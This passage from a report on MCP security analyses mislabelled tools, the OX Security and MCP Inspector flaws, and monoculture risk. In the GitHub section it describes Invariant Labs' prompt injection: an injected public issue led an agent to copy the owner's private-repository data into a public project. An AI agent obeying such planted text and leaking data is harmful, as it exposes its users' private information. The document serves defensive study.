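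*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers hosted servers, with a census of 98,291 tools in the registry on 27 July. The destructive label was present on 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked as read-only, and the label has no meaning for a tool that changes nothing. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive label that applied, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy something. One publisher accounted for much of the labelling. Without that publisher, about 38% of tools would have had the destructive label, close to the 41% of tools with any label in Afsar's sample.

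*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the labels' accuracy because it compares them with source code. The researchers sampled tools from 1,000 registry projects. Two language models classified each tool, and a third settled disagreements. Two people checked 60 classifications and mostly agreed. The researchers estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step in the server. Another 20% have the label but no confirmation step. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 43–88% and 6–44%.

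Because MCP's defaults are cautious, a label that wrongly marks a tool as safe is worse than a missing one. Yao and colleagues' results imply that about 5% of the destructive tools their software flagged were wrongly labeled safe and had no confirmation step. When they included tools the software had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6%.

Some of those labels may be defensible. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because nobody can undo it, whereas MCP's label refers to changes that destroy something, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tool that deletes customer records. Before a company lets its agents skip approval for "safe" tools, it should check the labels on its own servers.

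None of the three studies gives the share of servers whose labels are all correct. The census of hosted servers did not call any tools, and it concludes that comparing labels with behaviour requires analysing each implementation.

### The OX Security report

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) describes how MCP's official software kits start local servers. An application gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it. If the application lets an outsider influence that command, the outsider can run programs on the machine and reach its data and passwords.

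OX ran commands on six live production platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had patches when OX published its findings. This is good evidence that the problem is real and affects more than one developer.

OX's larger numbers are much less certain. It puts the reach at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances. The 200,000 is an estimate, and the downloads include applications that never give outsiders access to the command. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentator's blog post, puts the number of public servers at 7,374 and describes them as confirmed vulnerable, but OX's summary calls them only "publicly accessible". The number is close to the 7,973 live servers of all kinds that Zhou and colleagues found, so OX may have counted public servers in general, not just vulnerable ones.

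OX asked Anthropic to change the design, and Anthropic declined. In the reply quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic said the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain replied that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input. The developers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, did not consider it a vulnerability.

The MCP project's rules support Anthropic's position. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the kits do not protect an application from a malicious local server, because anyone who runs such a server has already let it execute code. The security company Cantina notes that MCP's guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for the user's explicit consent and a sandbox. Smimite argues in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that OX's technical finding is narrower than its headline suggests.

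Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to start programs. The mistake in each product was to let an outsider choose the program. But every developer who uses the kits has to prevent this mistake separately, and OX's list shows how often they fail. OX proposed that the kits accept only approved commands, which would protect many carelessly written applications at once, but not all of them. Upsonic, one of the products on the list, already restricted commands this way, and OX found that an attacker could get around the restriction.

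For now, each company has to address these problems itself. OX advises keeping outside input away from server settings, running MCP software in a sandbox and installing updates. It also recommends using only verified directories of servers, which is sensible because nine of eleven MCP directories accepted a malicious test entry from OX. OX sells products that detect these problems, so it benefits from attention to them, but following its advice doesn't require buying anything.

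### The MCP Inspector flaw

MCP Inspector is the MCP project's tool for testing and debugging servers. Before version 0.14.1, one part of the Inspector accepted requests without checking who sent them, so an attacker could run commands on the developer's machine. NIST's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

The maintainers added the missing check, and developers had to install version 0.14.1 or later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Neither record gives a count of affected machines.

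The Inspector belongs to the MCP project, but the flaw was in that one product. Agents can use MCP without the Inspector, so a company whose developers never ran it had nothing to fix. The flaw was probably more widespread than it would have been in a little-known tool, because the Inspector is an official one.

### Over-broad access through GitHub's server

The NSA used GitHub's MCP server as an example of excessive permissions. Invariant Labs' first-hand account, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), shows that an attacker can exploit these permissions without a malicious tool. Invariant placed a prompt injection in a public project's list of reported issues. When the project's owner asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent copied information from the owner's private projects into the public one.

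The server's code worked as GitHub intended. The agent could read the private projects because it was using the owner's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports. The problem could affect any agent with similar access, whichever model or client it used. Invariant demonstrated the attack on projects set up for the purpose and gave no count of real victims.

Human approval offered limited protection. Invariant used Claude Desktop in the demonstration, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. But according to Invariant, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the agent does.

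Invariant argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. It recommended limiting an agent's access to the projects it needs and monitoring its tool calls. It also published a rule for its own product that confines an agent to one project per session, so an agent that has read a public project cannot open a private one in the same session.

GitHub has since made such attacks harder. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now removes hidden text from issues and code proposals by default. This filter misses malicious instructions in visible text. GitHub also added an optional Lockdown mode, which keeps content by untrusted contributors to public projects away from the agent, including any visible instructions. In January, GitHub (2026) began filtering the available tools by OAuth scope.

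GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a later flaw in Lockdown mode itself. When a server with several users ran over HTTP with Lockdown mode on, it could run its Lockdown queries with the first user's credentials, whoever made the request. Unlike the original problem, this was an ordinary programming error that GitHub could fix in its own code.

### Sorting the flaws by origin

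Only flaws in the protocol or in a shared library are direct drawbacks of convergence on MCP. A bug in one product, or an unwise setting, could do the same damage even if every framework had its own connectors.

| Case | Main origin | Known reach | Direct cost of convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local commands (OX Security) | Shared library, combined with unsafe use in products | Ten listed products; the 200,000 is an estimate | Partly |
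| Open client registration | Protocol guidance, combined with lax servers | 114 of 119 tested servers | Partly |
| MCP Inspector | One product | No published count | No |
| Lockdown mode | One product | Multi-user HTTP servers with the mode on | No |
| Broad access through GitHub's server | Configuration | Any agent with similar access; no count of victims | No |
| Open customer-record system | Configuration | One server with more than 5,000 records | No |

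Convergence contributed to the flaws in the OX case because the official kits spread the same risky default to many products. If the default is secure, as Anthropic says, all the flaws are in the products.

Open client registration is a similar case. MCP's March 2025 version recommended automatic registration, and the November version kept it mainly for compatibility with older software. Server developers failed to restrict the feature, but 114 of 119 servers shared the flaw, so the developers are unlikely to have all been careless independently. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers used the feature because it came with ready-made OAuth software and made it easy to connect new clients.

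The GitHub case could just as well have happened without MCP, because an agent with a custom connector can also read a malicious issue and misuse a broad token. MCP contributed indirectly by making it easier to connect many different agents to the same server, which exposed more agents to the problem. For the same reason, more agents benefited when GitHub improved the server's defaults.

Larger collections also contain many flaws in individual products. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) assembled 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Padilla filed 68 reports after manual checks, and in each of the three published examples described in detail, one server failed to check its input. A security team would therefore still have many separate bugs to fix even if the protocol and its official kits were perfect. These collections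 can't show how rare protocol flaws are, because the researchers looked for flaws in servers.

### How a common protocol helped the response

The clearest benefit of a shared protocol is that it makes exposed servers easier to find. Zhou and colleagues could recognise nearly 8,000 servers by their replies to one standard message, which attackers can also send. Padilla could run the same tests on servers by many different developers. If every framework and tool had used a separate connector, researchers would have needed many more scanners.

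Finding a server is easier than judging whether it is safe. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which manual checking confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners. Padilla has not yet measured the error rate of the audit software against a set of known flaws. A company can use these scanners to decide what to inspect, but it shouldn't block servers automatically based on their results alone.

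The next benefit is shared fixes. Under the MCP project's policy, when someone reports a flaw in one official kit, maintainers check whether the other kits have it too and coordinate to release fixes and warnings together. According to the policy, many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns or protocol behaviour that several kits share. The policy gives no figures on how quickly fixes arrive, and developers still have to update their applications.

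In December 2025, GitHub finished moving its MCP server from a community software development kit (SDK) to the official SDK for the Go programming language. The server can now benefit from coordinated fixes to the official SDKs, but it will also inherit any flaws in the Go SDK.

A fix on a widely used server can also reach many agents at once. When GitHub turned on text filtering by default, the filter applied regardless of which framework requested the text. Users of GitHub's hosted server did not need a new adapter, but those running their own copy had to update it.

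There is less evidence for central blocking. Invariant, describing its own product, says its scanning software can act as a proxy and inspect MCP traffic without changes to the agents. Model Context Protocol's security group expects interceptors, components that can act on MCP messages in transit, to be where security decisions are mainly enforced while agents run. But none of the reports on these cases describes a company that used a gateway to block the flaw for all its agents.

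A gateway would not have helped in every case. In the OX case, the harmful command runs when the application starts a local server, before a gateway has any tool call to check. The Inspector flaw did not involve an agent's tool calls either. A gateway that required a login would have protected the customer-record system, provided the company also blocked direct connections to the server. In the GitHub case, a gateway could have applied Invariant's rule of one project per session, because each tool call's arguments include the project's name, but it would have had to keep a record of which project the agent opened first.

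## Whether a common protocol concentrates risk

A common protocol helps attackers as well as defenders. Security researchers have argued about this kind of trade-off since a 2003 debate over Microsoft Windows. They call it a monoculture when most systems rely on the same component and so share its flaws. How far MCP creates a monoculture depends on whether its users share only a specification, or also the same code or gateway.

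### The argument about Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. The report called this cascade failure. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw, so the report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

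In the same report, Geer and colleagues called for more shared standards. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interface specifications so that other companies could write replacements for its programs. MCP is an open specification that anyone can implement, so it is closer to what they recommended than to what they criticised. Their warning applies more directly to the software kits that most MCP developers use.

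One early objection to diversity was cost. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith points out that an airline standardises its fleet to save on maintenance, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from one flaw, but thought it would struggle to find more than three such systems.

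Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. He adds that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that a network with several kinds of software can be attacked through any of them. Schneier still considers monocultures dangerous, but thinks some are unavoidable because computers need common protocols to communicate.

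In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers, and a workshop of experts considered the risks. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by what they exploit:

| Attack exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|
| Careless settings | Helps, because experts can design one safe configuration and lock it |
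| Programming errors | Hurts, because every machine has the same error |
| Trust between machines | Can help, because varied software gives an attacker more ways to reach a first machine that the others trust |

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead but add automated diversity, which randomly varies details such as the memory layout on each machine. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defended this combination. Many of the problems researchers have found in live MCP servers, such as missing logins, come from careless settings, so uniform safe defaults would help with those.

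### A model of shared exposure

A simple model shows why both sides have a point. Suppose several components divide a market, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each component has a serious flaw with probability p, independently of the others, and a flaw exposes every system that uses the component. The expected share of exposed systems is

w₁p + w₂p + … = p

Dividing the market therefore doesn't reduce the average exposure. It reduces the variance, which measures how far the exposed share tends to fall from that average:

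Variance = p(1 − p)(w₁² + w₂² + …)

With p = 0.1 and equal market shares, the results are as follows. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Components | Expected share exposed | Chance that every system is exposed | Chance that some system is exposed | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 30 points |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% | 0.045 | 21 points |
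| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 34% | 0.0225 | 15 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0.00000001% | 65% | 0.009 | 9 points |

Unequal shares weaken the effect. If one of four components has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.52 and the variance is 0.047, slightly higher than with two equal components.

Geer and colleagues worried mainly about every system failing at once, while Schneier's objection about mixed networks concerns the chance that at least one fails. Schneier also wrote that two kinds of software are little better than one, which is too pessimistic in this model because a second component cuts the chance of total exposure from 10% to 1%.

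The right measure depends on how harm grows with the share of systems exposed. Suppose it grows with the square of that share, because a country can cope with a few failed systems but not with all of them. If total exposure causes a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.10 with one component and 0.0325 with four. Now take a company whose support agents use four frameworks, each with its own route to the customer database. If one flawed framework is enough for an attacker to delete every customer record, using four frameworks instead of one raises the risk from 10% to 34%. Diversity can therefore benefit society while making an individual company less safe.

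Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* applies the same arithmetic to individual computers. If each of y computers has a probability x of infection, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. For 5,000 computers, this chance exceeds one half when x is above about 1 in 7,200. Geer assumes that one infected computer will infect others, which is more plausible when the computers are alike.

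*The Evolution of Security*, a later essay by Geer in ACM Queue, describes a partial parallel in honeybees. Queens mate with many males, which makes their colonies genetically diverse. In an experiment, diverse colonies were as likely to become infected as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived and the results varied less. The bees in a colony also share one system of chemical signals, so a colony combines varied individuals with a common protocol. The lower variance matches the model, but the higher average survival doesn't, because diversity doesn't affect the average in the model.

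### The argument applied to MCP

Gaire and colleagues warn that attackers can reuse one successful pattern, such as a malicious server configuration, against many MCP implementations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* likewise argues that a standard design makes it easier to write attacks that work on many servers.

In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) call the libraries behind MCP servers a monoculture. Of the 8,060 servers they examined, more than 93% were written in JavaScript or Python. They also warn that a flaw in the Spring framework could affect many servers at once because most Java servers use it, but only 1.6% of the servers were written in Java. The figure for JavaScript and Python also overstates how much code the servers share, because two programs in the same language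 may have few libraries in common.

However, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists better security, governance and auditability among the benefits of agent protocols. It also argues that a protocol makes models and other components easier to replace. This matters for monoculture because a company that can replace a flawed component quickly is less dependent on it.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) accepts that consistent implementation usually improves security, but warns that a malicious tool that follows the standard could compromise several parts of a system. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn’t inevitable* that defenders can invest in shared controls more easily for one dominant protocol than for a thousand custom interfaces, but that thousands of servers may also copy the same unsafe default.

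Stanley compares two earlier standards. OAuth began with several risky patterns, and its users gradually agreed on safer ones and on tests for them. UPnP, which lets household devices find each other on a network, spread with convenient but unsafe defaults, and many careful operators disabled it. These cases suggest that MCP's defaults matter more than its popularity, although two examples can't show which path MCP will take.

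### Correlated flaws, scrutiny and repair

The model's weakest assumption is that flaws are independent, though research on ordinary software gives it some support. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a study of 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007, which found that the same exploit could not compromise different web-server components.

Agents built on different frameworks can still have weaknesses in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. A hidden instruction that works against the model may therefore work against a company's agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI. Two frameworks can also depend on the same library.

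Even a small chance of a shared flaw greatly raises the chance that all four systems are exposed at once. Suppose each component still has a 10% chance of a flaw, but this includes a 2% chance of a flaw in something all four share. The chance that every system is exposed then rises from 0.01% to about 2%, while the chance that at least one is exposed falls only from 34% to 30%. A company that pays to run four frameworks on one model may therefore get little protection against all of them failing together.

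The alternatives may also be worse. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated whole networks and found that diversity doesn't necessarily improve security, because the result depends on how vulnerable each implementation is. If the company has one component with a 10% chance of a flaw, adds three with a 30% chance each, and uses all four equally, the expected exposed share rises from 10% to 25%.

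Scrutiny could lower p for a common component. If it cut p from 10% to 2%, a single component would have a 2% chance of exposing everything, about the same chance as for the four components with a common cause. Its expected exposure would be a fifth of theirs. But Freedom to Tinker (2004) describes a "monoculture penalty", an added risk that arises because attackers prefer common targets and infections spread more easily among them.

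Evidence from the official MCP kits suggests that wide use isn't enough to find every flaw. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the kits with the specification and confirmed 13 places in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit where a rule wasn't enforced. For example, the Python kit accepted 1001 for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. The same versions had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance tests, which observe running software from outside. Many of these gaps may be harmless, but they show that everyone who relies on a shared test can miss the same flaws.

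One fix can repair a common component for all its users, but only once they install it. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months, according to Geer and colleagues. Among the MCP servers that Guo and colleagues studied, developers had updated 40.9% in the previous 90 days but had left 21.9% untouched for over a year.

*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how slowly a protocol change spreads. The team probed 1,000 server addresses from the official registry in October and November 2026. In November, 549 addresses revealed which protocol versions they supported, and 72.9% of those showed only versions from before the July revision. Of the 422 addresses that had shown only old versions in October and still gave a usable answer in November, 27 had added the July revision.

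Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain, which suggests that one operator may have upgraded many servers together. Defenders of common systems hope for this kind of faster repair, but here it depended on shared hosting as well as a shared protocol. An old protocol version doesn't prove that a server has an unpatched flaw, because developers can fix their code without adopting the new version.

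### Specification, code and gateway

MCP users can share a specification without sharing code, and they can share code without sending their calls through the same gateway. Each kind of sharing exposes them to different failures:

| What users share | What one flaw can affect | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A specification with several implementations | Every implementation that follows a flawed rule, though a coding error usually affects only one | The specification's maintainers, then the developers of each kit and application |
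| One implementation, such as a software kit | Every application that uses the flawed part | The kit's maintainers, then the developers of each application |
| One gateway that holds many credentials | Every system those credentials open | The gateway's operator, who can stop traffic, and the owners of the systems, who can revoke the credentials |

A shared specification mainly raises the risk of a common design flaw. Schneider notes that using varied software doesn't help when the meaning of the interface is misguided. MCP makes consent optional, which is a milder example. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied 1,723 open-source applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* and found that only 37.2% hold a tool call until someone approves it. Although developers wrote the other applications separately, most agents in them could delete a customer record without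 asking for approval.

Coding errors are less likely to affect every implementation. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) examined ten official kits and counted 1,270 cases in which a kit did not implement a clause of the specification. Some of this variation protects users, because an attack on one kit may fail on another. But the variation also hurts oversight, because kits that are different enough to fail separately can't behave identically under every control.

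Shared code raises the risk that many applications will have the same programming error or unsafe default. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of the applications use an official kit, while the rest have their own client code. The official kits are separate programs for different languages, so a bug in one kit would not affect the full 81.1%.

The languages in Guo and colleagues' study give a rough idea of the concentration among servers. If all servers in each language used the same kit, the kits' squared shares would add up to about 0.45. That is equivalent to 2.2 equally used kits, far fewer than the ten official ones. The actual sum could be lower because servers in one language can use different kits, but flaws shared across kits would increase the risk.

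Sun and colleagues also tested whether gaps in the kits reach working software. Two gaps concerned fields that should contain a valid web address, and all 32 public servers that completed the opening exchange accepted malformed values in both. This is consistent with servers inheriting gaps from their kits, but an outside test can't prove where a gap came from, a point Sun and colleagues make about other tools.

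*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that MCP needs both code fixes and clearer guidance in the protocol, because vulnerabilities occur in servers as well as in clients and kits.

A shared gateway raises the risk that one break-in exposes every system behind it. Suppose the company's gateway holds passwords for the customer database, the mail system and the payment service. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use all three, even if the MCP specification and every kit have no flaws. The attacker can also skip the check for a manager's approval, because that check runs in the gateway. A gateway outage would also stop all the agents' tool calls.

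The Air Force workshop considered a similar problem with servers that share one machine. Schneider describes the software that separates them as a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it controls every server. But administrators can monitor servers more closely when they share a machine. Similarly, a specialist team can monitor and update a gateway more easily than dozens of separate connectors.

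Gateways that connect different protocols can fail in another way. *AgentRFC* (2026) warns that security properties may hold within each protocol but break where a proxy joins them. For example, an action that needs consent under one protocol might reach its tool through another that has no consent step. The company would have to apply the deletion rule after any translation between protocols.

A common protocol doesn't require a gateway with this much power. The company can give the gateway short-lived tokens that don't permit deletions, and have the customer server accept a deletion only with a separate, signed approval for that customer. An attacker would then need more than control of the gateway to delete customer 4471. If many companies buy the same gateway software, they share its bugs, but each still has its own credentials. If they all use one provider's hosted gateway and it stores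 their credentials, a single break-in could reach all their customers.
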